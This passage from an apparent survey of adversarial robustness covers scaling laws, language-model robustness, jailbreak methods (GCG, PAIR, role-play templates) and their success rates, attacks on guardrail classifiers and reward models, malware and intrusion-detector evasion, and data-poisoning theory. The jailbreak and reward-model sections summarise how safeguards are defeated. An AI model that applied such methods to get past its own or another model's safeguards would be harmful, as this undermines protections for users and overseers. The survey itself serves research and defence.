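Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on 60,000 handwritten digits. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters, which is closer to the experimental results than the tens of thousands needed just to fit the labels. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, whereas the robust networks of 2021 had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The effective dimension is a guess, and the experiments measured ℓ∞ robustness on new images, while the law concerns ℓ2 smoothness and training error.

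### Without the assumption about the inputs

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the third assumption. For any distribution of inputs in a ball of radius 1, they proved a lower bound of about √(n/p) on the Lipschitz constant. This is smaller than the original bound by a factor of √d, so it does not rule out that 50,000 parameters are enough for CIFAR-10. They point out that networks with about a million parameters, far fewer than 150 million, have fitted CIFAR-10 robustly.

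They also proved a bound that holds for any number of parameters. A model that fits noisy labels on n examples in d dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of at least about n^(1/d). As n grows, the examples lie closer together, so a model that fits conflicting labels has to change its output over shorter distances. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions the bound is 1.004, which is too low to matter, but in ten dimensions it would be about 3. As in the earlier calculation about wrong labels, more data can reduce robustness if the model memorises the noise.

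All these bounds concern the training data, and Bubeck and Sellke left open how they relate to robustness on new inputs. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two. Let σ² be the noise level, L the Lipschitz constant and ε the ℓ2 budget. The squared error under attack is then higher on new inputs than on the training set by at least

σ² − (√(training error without attack) + Lε)².

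With a noise level of 0.04, a perfect fit and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.03. The smooth model does well on its training examples even under attack, but no model's error on new inputs can fall below the noise level. More and colleagues also show that the n^(1/d) bound keeps its form when they derive it from robust generalisation over all smooth functions. When they consider only functions with small error, the bound also depends on the budget. Their analysis does not involve the number of parameters, so it leaves open whether larger models generalise more robustly.

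### Scaling up adversarial training

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% in six years, and that the best models were often very large ones from industrial laboratories. To find out how much of this progress computing power could explain, they trained 320 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters, varying the loss, the activation function, the strength of the training attack and the use of generated images.

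The best robust accuracy at each level of computation grew roughly as computation to the power 0.01, so ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by only about 1.02, for example from 70% to 71.6%. Model size mattered more when the training set included a million generated images. Without them, the choice of loss and the averaging of weights during training made more difference.

The following year, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* modelled size and data separately. Its researchers trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, covering 233 combinations of model and dataset. For N parameters and D images of a given quality, they fitted

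loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where E is the loss that remains however large both become. With good images, the most efficient plan was to increase N and D at about the same rate. Earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their training sets. A network with 79 million parameters and more data reached 71.6%, about a point more than a 267-million-parameter network that had used the same amount of computation.

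The fitted laws put the ceiling near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the study's best model used. The researchers estimated that this would take 25,000 of the leading chips of the time about 3,000 years. Such a long extrapolation could be far off, and it assumes training methods stay the same.

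The comparison with people also rests on a small test. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong. Their average accuracy was 90.5%, assuming they would have got all the other images right, compared with the model's 73.7%. Excluding 727 images that the attack had made unrecognisable or misleading raised the figures to 96.5% and 79.5%. Bad test images therefore better explain why accuracy stays below 100% than why the model does worse than people, since the gap remained about 17 points.

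These experiments neither confirm nor refute the law of robustness. In nearly all the runs used to fit the scaling laws, the network saw each generated image only once, so it had little chance to memorise noise.

The RobustBench leader in Bunzel's July 2026 compilation is a WideResNet-94-16 with a modification called MeanSparse, at 75.28%. It has the same basic architecture as the scaling study's 73.7% model, so the last 1.6 points did not come from a larger network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the scaling study's model first, probably because it used an older version of the leaderboard. Bunzel's list has no CIFAR-10 entry published after 2024, which could mean that progress has stalled or that researchers have stopped submitting models. Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. The 38 listed models for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, average 32% at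 the same budget, and the 30 for ImageNet average 47% at half the budget.

### Language models before and after adversarial training

Attacks on language models are rarely limited to a set distance from the original input. The attacker usually adds or rewrites text, and researchers report the attack's success rate. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured this rate only on inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes would not be mistaken for a lack of robustness.

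The experiments used classifiers made from two families of language model, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews and comparing the lengths of two words. The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the input and uses gradients to choose replacements for them that push the model towards a wrong answer.

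Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. The Pythia models share an architecture and training data, so these differences between tasks are good evidence that size alone does not guarantee robustness.

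Adversarial training had a larger and more consistent effect than model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation because each example took more to process. Those that started out more robust kept their advantage, but it did not grow.

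Size also helped when the attack changed slightly. Howe and colleagues trained models against adversarial text added at the end of the input, then tested them with the text inserted 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the beginning, no model's robustness carried over reliably.

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on the spam task. At every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed, so an attacker who also doubles their computation does better than before. But larger models took more computation to attack relative to the computation used to defend them. If that trend continued, defence would eventually need less computation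 than attack. This prediction extrapolates from one kind of defence, and none of the models they tested was large enough for it to happen.

### Jailbreaks and the price of an attempt

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation three kinds of jailbreak need, using 200 harmful requests and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure, and JailBroken applies ready-made templates such as role-play. The table shows the results, with computation in trillions of arithmetic operations.

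| Attack (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | Cost of reaching 50% success | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 → 174 → 400 | 99% → 81% → 73% |
| PAIR | 16 → 34 → 39 | 99% → 97% → 97% |
| JailBroken | 8 → 13 → 23 | 99% → 98% → 94% |

The compute needed for GCG rose 20-fold, but the largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the compute per GCG step is roughly proportional to model size. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a larger model. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance. However, templates still worked 94% of the time on the largest model, and an attacker can choose whichever working method needs the least compute.

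Training affected resistance to evasion more than size did. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, at several stages of training. All three attacks always succeeded against the version that had not yet learned to follow instructions. After the model was trained on example answers, their success rates fell to between 31% and 50%. Two further stages of training raised the rates to between 54% and 90%.

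Across model families, size does not reliably predict resistance. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), larger models tended to be more resistant, but with only seven models the correlation of −0.64 could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 31% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 62% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested ten models with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. In their standard mode, the smallest model (12 billion parameters) and the largest (a trillion) both failed at least 97% of the time. The most resistant was a version of the largest model that reasons before it answers.

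### Models that judge text

Larger language models sometimes do worse than smaller ones when they check or score text instead of writing it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested classifiers that flag harmful prompts. ShieldGemma's overall accuracy was 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, and LlamaGuard 3's was 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. Overall accuracy does not separate susceptibility to attack from ordinary mistakes.

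In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured attacks directly on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, which to their knowledge had not been adversarially trained. One attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score goes up. It succeeded 0.46% of the time on the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.56% on the one with 3 billion and 2.01% on the one with 8 billion.

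The other attacks edit a bad answer until it outscores the good one, and the middle-sized model resisted all of them best. Gradient-guided edits, for example, succeeded 86% of the time on the smallest model, 68% on the middle one and 88% on the largest. Both inserted sentences and gradient-guided edits succeeded most often on the largest model, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

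## Do the findings hold for malware and spam filters?

Most of the evidence so far comes from images, where an attacker can change every pixel by a small amount. Malware and spam detectors usually use discrete, sparse features. Drebin, a widely studied detector for Android apps, checks whether an app contains each string in a long list of permissions, system calls, web addresses and the like. Each feature is 1 if the string is present and 0 if it is not, so an attacker cannot change it slightly. A competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) used 1,461,078 such features, but the median app studied in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) contains only 199 strings.

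*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that an attacker can add a great deal to a program, because the altered version only has to keep working. Adding material to a file is usually safe, but removing a permission or a system call can break the program. In network traffic, attackers control what their own computer sends but not how the victim's computer replies.

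### Feature space and problem space

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the problem space, which contains programs or messages, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a model receives. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features x = φ(z). For images the two spaces are nearly the same, because an attacker can save new pixel values as a picture. For programs, there is generally no direct way to turn a chosen list of features back into a working program.

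A realistic attack has to meet four constraints:

- It uses only changes available to the attacker, who may be able to add code but not remove it.
- The altered object keeps the behaviour that the attacker needs.
- It looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change survives preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code.

Meeting these constraints usually alters other features too. If the attacker wants to change a program's features x by δ, the altered program has features x + δ + η, where η is the side effects. For example, a call to a system function needs valid parameters and supporting code, which may add other features. These side effects can make the program look more harmless or more suspicious.

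A small change in feature space can therefore be a large one in problem space, and vice versa. Changing one feature from 1 to 0 is the smallest possible change in feature space, but it may require rewriting the program. Adding code that never runs can change many features without the user noticing. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. A feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if the attacker can set every feature freely, which is true of pixels but rarely of programs.

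Attacks that ignore the constraints can produce impossible inputs. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack on network data assigned values as high as 247,739 to a feature that should hold a category code. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular data (data in rows and columns). Of these, 33 considered which features an attacker can change, and only 13 also covered the data's structure and the relationships between features.

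Impossible inputs do not always distort the results. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) attacked network intrusion detectors and checked whether the altered traffic records obeyed arithmetic rules, such as that bytes per second equal total bytes divided by duration. Depending on the attack, 74% to 93% of the records broke a rule. Enforcing the rules changed worst-case detection rates by less than four percentage points at realistic attack budgets.

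### When a few features carry the weight

Suppose a spam filter looks for ten words. Five are typical of spam and have positive weights, and five are typical of ordinary mail and have negative weights. The filter flags a message if the weights of the words it contains add up to 0 or more. Every spam message contains all five spam words and none of the others, and every ordinary message contains the other five and no spam words.

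In one version of the filter, one spam word has a weight of 3, the other four have 0.5 each, and the ordinary words have matching negative weights. A spam message scores 5. Removing the heaviest spam word and adding the heaviest ordinary word lowers the score to −1, so the spammer needs two changes to evade the filter. In a second version, each spam word has a weight of 1 and each ordinary word has a weight of −1. A spam message again scores 5, but each change lowers the score by 1, so the spammer needs six changes. Both versions classify all unaltered messages correctly.

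This reverses the earlier result for ℓ∞ budgets, where putting all the weight on one feature gave the widest margin. An attacker who can completely change a few features exploits only the largest weights, not the sum of all the weights.

A year before their study of transfer, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) used this reasoning in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* to strengthen Drebin, a linear SVM. If the absolute weights of d features sum to 1, changing one feature can lower the score by at most the largest absolute weight. This maximum is smallest, at 1/d, when all the absolute weights are equal. The researchers therefore trained a version called Sec-SVM that caps the size of every weight.

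The dataset contained 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, the detectors trained on 30,000 apps using the 10,000 most informative features, with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless apps raised a false alarm. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than Drebin. When the attacker knew the whole model, changing two features lowered Drebin's detection rate to 60%, but lowering Sec-SVM's that far took fifteen changes. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in Drebin and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

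Spreading weights evenly across features protects a detector only up to a point. After enough changes, the malicious apps had nearly the same features as harmless ones, and no learning algorithm can separate identical inputs. Counting the features an attacker must change can also overstate the protection. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both Drebin and Sec-SVM by adding code from harmless apps, using a collection of about 170,000 apps. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, but every app that their software altered without crashing evaded the detector it was meant to evade. The apps altered to evade Sec-SVM differed little in size and other statistics from those altered to evade Drebin.

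Evenness is also a poor predictor when it is measured from the weights alone. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, tested an established measure,

evenness = 2/(d − 1) × (d − S₁ − S₂ − … − S_d),

where S_k is the share of the total absolute weight that the k heaviest features hold. It is 0 if one feature has all the weight and 1 if all weights are equal. The two ten-word filters score 0.56 and 1. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and compared their evenness with the average number of changes needed to evade them. The correlation was almost zero.

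They suggest this is because the measure ignores the data. For example, a spam word with a large weight helps the attacker only if the message contains it. The 200 classifiers may also have differed too little in evenness to show an effect, whereas Demontis and colleagues forced a large difference.

### Why fewer features can mean less security

Designers often discard features to save computing time. In the ten-word filter, the five spam words always occur together, so a filter with one spam word and one ordinary word would be just as accurate. With weights of 1 and −1, however, a spammer could evade the smaller filter with two changes instead of six, because each discarded pair of words had forced the spammer to make another change.

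Zhang and colleagues tested whether a better choice of features would help. The usual method adds one feature at a time, each time picking the one that most improves accuracy. Theirs picks the feature that most improves

accuracy + λ × (average number of changes needed to evade the classifier),

where λ sets the importance of security and the second term is rescaled at each step. They chose subsets of 500 words for a linear spam filter. The two methods gave similar detection rates on unaltered spam, but under attack their method always did significantly better. The improvement was limited. An attacker who knew the chosen words and could change 20 of them evaded the filter almost every time, even without access to the filter itself.

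They repeated the test on PDF files with an RBF SVM that used the counts of up to 114 keywords. The attacker could only add keywords. Their method again did better in most cases, though few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the model. It mainly selected keywords that were more common in malicious files. An attacker who can't remove keywords has difficulty matching the low counts of a harmless file.

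*Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) argues instead that selecting features can reduce evasion, using a normalised measure to compare models with different numbers of features. Normalising can reverse a ranking. The spammer needs two edits to evade the two-word filter and six to evade the ten-word filter, but these are 100% and 60% of each filter's features, so the smaller filter ranks as harder to evade on the normalised measure.

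The choice of which features to keep can matter more than how many are kept. Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs, with 40 features chosen to be hard for attackers to change. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs that each model had detected. The table gives results for EMBER, then for the 40 features. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malicious program a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

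| Model (Gimenez and colleagues) | AUC without attack | Malware still detected after every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% → 83.7% | 0% → 93.5% |
| Neural network | 91.6% → 89.9% | 82.0% → 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% → 94.6% | 81.0% → 98.5% |
| Boosted trees | 97.5% → 92.3% | 75.0% → 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% → 76.2% | 73.5% → 100% |

With the 40 features, the differences in robustness between models nearly disappeared. Each attack had only 60 seconds and no access to the model's internals, so a stronger attacker might do better.

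### When attackers can only add

The score of the monotone trees in the table never falls when a feature rises. If attackers can only raise features, adding material cannot help them evade such a model. The ten-word filter would be monotone if the ordinary words had zero weight. Gimenez and colleagues also proved that any detector robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone one on suitably transformed features.

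The protection fails if attackers can lower a feature's value. EMBER's features include the share of a file that each byte value makes up, and adding some bytes lowers the share of the others. This helps explain why the monotone trees were no more robust than ordinary ones on EMBER.

Monotone detectors also tend to miss more malware, because they cannot treat any feature as a sign that a program is harmless. Herzog and colleagues cite one whose detection rate was about 13% lower. They designed MalSets to avoid this loss. A linear model or ordinary neural network first adds up the contributions of all features, so enough harmless features can cancel the suspicious ones. MalSets instead keeps the largest value that any feature produces on each of its internal measures, then combines these values with positive weights.

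The detector was trained on Android apps from 2021 and tested on 30 months of later apps, with monthly updates. None of five attacks evaded it, even when they inserted as many as 100 pieces of harmless code into an app. Under attack, it also balanced missed malware and false alarms better than the other detectors compared. Its robustness guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or disguise features.

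### Which image results carry over?

Tree ensembles were the easiest models to evade on handwritten digits, but Zaro found the opposite for intrusion detectors. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features in each traffic record. With a budget of 0.2, they could roughly double a typical feature, and with 0.5 they could multiply it by about five. The table gives the percentage of malicious traffic detected, with thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate. Without an attack, all four models detected at least 99.9%.

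| Model (Zaro) | Random changes, 0.5 | Strongest attack, 0.2 | Strongest attack, 0.5 | Unseen type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 76.2 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 40.2 |
| Convolutional network | 96.7 | 90.9 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Transformer | 98.8 | 94.6 | 66.7 | 22.8 |

Zaro also ran the exact search that Kantchelian and colleagues had applied to digits. It proved that at least 98.8% of the malicious records could not be hidden from either ensemble by any permitted change at the larger budget, so the trees' scores are not due to a weak attack. One possible reason, which Zaro did not test, is that many of the trees' splits use features the attacker can't control, such as the victim's replies.

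*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports the reverse ranking. A random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% at a budget of 0.01, while a convolutional network still had 85.4% accuracy under the stronger of two attacks. This resembles the result on digits, where tiny changes crossed thresholds in many trees. The two studies' budgets are not comparable, and the conflict may come from differences in which features the attacker could change. Attacking the same forest with and without Zaro's restriction would test this.

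Kernel methods also give mixed results. Yadav and colleagues used an attack that respects the constraints of tabular data, and found kernel classifiers more robust than a neural network on phishing and bank marketing data but less robust on census data. The ranking of model classes by robustness therefore does not transfer reliably from images to tabular data, or even from one tabular dataset to another.

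Other findings from image classifiers apply better to malware and spam filters. Random changes did far less damage to Zaro's neural networks than adversarial changes of the same size. In experiments by Gimenez and colleagues, adversarial training raised the robustness of tree ensembles on the malware dataset EMBER to about 95% without lowering their AUC.

Random forests resisted poisoning on digits, but this finding holds less well for malware. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) flipped training labels in malware data and found that a random forest was the least robust model tested. The digit attack was not designed for forests, which may explain the difference.

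The last column of Zaro's table shows how much of a new family of network attacks each detector caught, measured by leaving one family at a time out of the training data. XGBoost was as robust as the random forest to altered versions of known attacks, but it detected only about half as much of the unseen traffic. Robustness to small changes in known attacks is therefore little evidence that a detector will catch new ones.

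### Do real attackers use gradients?

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who used gradients in a real attack. Both accounts rely on work by the same group, and successful evasions may never come to light. Documented cases can also make real attacks seem more common than they are. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics carried out some supposedly real-world attacks without malice.

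Deployed systems can still be vulnerable. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that transferred adversarial examples could fool a neural network in Gmail's malware detection pipeline.

Attackers who know less about a model generally do less damage. At Zaro's larger budget, the convolutional network detected 22% of malicious traffic when the attacker used the network's own gradients and 76% when the gradients came from a stand-in model. But the most damaging attack on that network, which cut detection to 19%, used no gradients and instead repeatedly queried the detector's score. Keeping gradients secret therefore offers little protection if attackers can see the scores, though outsiders can't normally query intrusion detectors.

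## Why are some datasets easier to poison than others?

The classic limit mentioned at the start, a poisoned share of e/(1 + e) for an error of e, comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. It assumes a worst-case attacker who knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives the proof, which relies on a single input. Suppose 10% of clean examples are copies of one message, and two possible rules disagree only about whether that message is spam. Of 1,000 clean examples, 100 show the message with its correct label. The attacker adds 100 copies with the opposite label. The message now appears equally often with each label, whichever rule is true, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess means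 an error of 10%. The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 examples, or about 9%, which is the limit for an error of 10%.

Making a new random guess each time the message appears would give an error of 5% under either rule. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomised answers can halve the worst-case error in general, using a reasonable number of examples. An error of e then corresponds to a malicious share of 2e/(1 + 2e), or about 17% for an error of 10%. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the limit in this form. Blanc also showed that fixed answers do worse only because of inputs that are repeated many times, like this message.

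Few real datasets contain a single input that makes up 10% of the examples. A mislabelled example usually has many correctly labelled neighbours, and a simple model can't fit that example without getting some of its neighbours wrong. Real data can therefore be much harder to poison than the worst case.

Datasets can also be easier to poison than the limit implies, because the limit applies to the best possible learner. Suppose a linear classifier fits all the clean data, and an attacker adds three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. A learner that finds the linear classifier with the fewest training mistakes will get at most three of every 100 clean examples wrong. But finding that classifier is generally intractable, so an SVM minimises the hinge loss instead. This loss is 0 for an example that scores at least 1 on the correct side, and rises by 1 for every point the score falls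 short. Three poisoned examples that each score 20 on the wrong side have a total loss of 63, while 30 clean examples that each score 1 on the wrong side have a total loss of 60. An SVM can therefore reduce its loss by getting 30 clean examples wrong in order to fit three extreme poisoned ones.

### Separation, spread and room for poison

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on undefended linear SVMs and logistic regression. The attacker knew the training data and the algorithm, and could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean training set. The four attacks mostly did similar damage to any one dataset, but the damage varied more than tenfold between datasets.

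Suya and colleagues explain the variation with three quantities. All are measured along the direction of the weights w that the model learns from clean data, where an input x has the position w·x:

- Separation (Sep) is the distance between the average positions of the two classes.
- Spread (SD) is the standard deviation of positions within a class, averaged over the classes as a variance.
- Size is the distance between the two most extreme positions where the attacker may place poison.

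In the two-number spam filter, the position is the sum of the two scores. Ordinary messages average 4 and spam averages 12, so Sep is 8. Every message is 1 away from its class average, so SD is 1. The sum can run from 0 to 20, so Size is 20. Multiplying the weights by a constant would change all three quantities without changing any decision, so the researchers use the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size, which are 8 and 0.4 here. A dataset should be hard to poison when both ratios are high.

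The table gives their SVM results, with errors in percent. The first three digit pairs come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adult contains census records, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and Enron contains emails to sort into spam and ordinary mail.

| Dataset (Suya and colleagues) | Error without poison | Increase with 3% poison | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
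| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A dataset's error without poison is a poor predictor of its vulnerability to poisoning. Adult had by far the highest error without poison, yet poison added only about three percentage points. Filtering Enron to remove the 3% of messages nearest the decision boundary nearly eliminated its error without poison but did not reduce the damage from poison.

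The ratios use only test inputs that the clean model classifies correctly. When Suya and colleagues also included the many misclassified inputs in Adult, the ratios matched the final error but no longer matched the increase in error. The increases are lower bounds, since a better attack might do more damage.

A theorem explains why Size matters. For an SVM, if the attacker adds r poisoned examples per clean example, then

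error after the best attack ≤ clean model's loss on clean data + r × (1 + Size).

The poisoned model minimises the total loss on clean and poisoned data, so its total can't exceed the clean model's total on the same data. The clean model's loss on any poisoned example is at most 1 + Size. With a clean loss of 0.02, 3% poison and a Size of 4, the error can't exceed 17%. With a Size of 40, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the error.

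### When poison reverses the classifier

Suya and colleagues derived the exact optimal attack on a simplified SVM with one-dimensional inputs. Each class follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and the two classes are equally common. The model's weight must be +1 or −1, so training chooses only a threshold and which side of it is positive. The attacker can place poisoned points anywhere between −u and u.

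The best attack puts all the poison at the two ends, with the wrong labels. If the ends are close, the attack only shifts the threshold, but if they are far enough away, fitting the poison reduces the loss so much that training reverses the classifier.

Suppose the classes average −2 and +2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker adds 3% poison. The error without poison is 2.28%. With u = 10, the formula gives 2.36%, so the attack is almost harmless. With u = 100, the classifier reverses and the error is 97.7%. The reversal happens at about u = 96. If the classes average −1 and +1 instead, it happens at about u = 53, because the reversed classifier then fits the clean data less badly.

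Unlike this SVM, an ordinary one can also shrink its weights, so real datasets need not show such a sudden switch. For those datasets, Suya and colleagues claim only that Sep/SD and Sep/Size correlate with vulnerability, though they also tried changing these quantities directly. Filtering extreme training examples out of Enron raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 and left Sep/SD at 1.18, but reduced the damage only from 31.9 to 25.6 points. The digits 4 and 9 have a similar Sep/Size but a much higher Sep/SD, and poisoning did only 6.6 points of damage there. Limiting the room for poison is therefore probably not enough when the classes overlap.

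They also trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from networks at different stages of training. Better features raised both ratios and reduced the damage, with a correlation of −0.98 between the damage and each ratio. The same photographs can therefore be easy or hard to poison, depending on how the system represents them. The networks that supplied the features were trained on clean data, and an attacker who could poison that training might undo the benefit.

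### Groups within a dataset

An attacker may care about only some inputs, such as loan applications from one group of people. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) studies attacks that try to make a linear SVM misclassify at least half of a chosen group. It measures difficulty by the size of the smallest successful poisoning set found, relative to the size of the clean training set.

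On artificial datasets with poorly separated classes, nearly all groups were easy to attack. On well-separated datasets, difficulty depended much more on the targeted group, including its position within its class. A straight boundary can cut off a group at the edge of its class while misclassifying few other inputs. A straight boundary that misclassifies a group in the middle usually misclassifies many of the group's neighbours too.

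Rose and colleagues capture this cost by comparing two models. One is the clean model. The other, the target model, misclassifies the group but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible. The measure is

loss difference = target model's loss on clean data − clean model's loss on clean data.

Training selects the model with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned examples have to make up the difference between the target model's loss on the clean data and that of the model trained without poison. If the difference is 60 and each poisoned example can reduce it by at most 6, the attacker needs at least ten examples. A difference of 600 would require at least 100.

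The loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty on the artificial data and in more than 2,700 attacks on groups in the Adult dataset. Descriptions that a person would find meaningful were less reliable. Some were related to difficulty among selected groups, but the researchers found them hard to extend to other groups.

### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how many poisoned examples any defence can tolerate when an attack targets a single input. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify that input reliably, and the training set contains N examples, the conjectured limit is about N/n, up to a constant factor. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the data and can both add and remove examples.

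Suppose 50,000 training images are split equally among 100 classes, and a perfect feature extractor has already grouped them into 100 clusters of 500. The learner only has to match each cluster to its label. About 100 random examples are likely to include one from any given cluster, so the number of examples needed, n, is about 100. With a training set of size N = 50,000, N/n is about 500. If an attacker swaps the labels on half the cat images and half the dog images, both labels are equally common in both clusters, and the learner has no basis for matching them. This attack takes 500 relabelled images, or 1,000 changes if each relabelling counts as a removal and an addition. If tolerance scales with N/n, an input that needed ten times as many examples to learn would tolerate only a tenth as much poison.

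Wang and colleagues support the conjecture with proofs for this clustered task, for a task that requires memorising unrelated inputs, and for classes that follow spherical Gaussian distributions in many dimensions. In the last case, an input almost equally far from two class centres is hard to learn and easy to poison.

The general argument considers two possible data sources that call for different answers. If the sources differ by a share δ, a learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can disguise one as the other by changing a share δ of the data. However, the learner may need far more than 1/δ examples. For a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time, 1/δ is 100, but telling them apart takes roughly 10,000 tosses. The conjecture would therefore put the limit near 0.01%, although an attacker would have to alter about 0.5% of a very long record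 to mislead someone who counts the heads. This means the conjecture can be far too pessimistic when labels are noisy. The proof for bell curves has the same gap, because it gives only a lower limit on the number of examples needed.

Suya and colleagues object instead that the conjecture covers attackers who can remove clean examples, so it may exaggerate what indiscriminate attackers who can only add examples can achieve. They also point out that n is usually unknown.

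### Which inputs are easy targets?

An attack's average success rate can hide large differences between inputs if some are harder to learn than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested this on CIFAR-10. Their attacker imperceptibly alters 1% of the training images, keeps the correct labels, and tries to make the network give one test image a chosen wrong label. Across 100 target photographs of planes, the average success rate was 79%, but about 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

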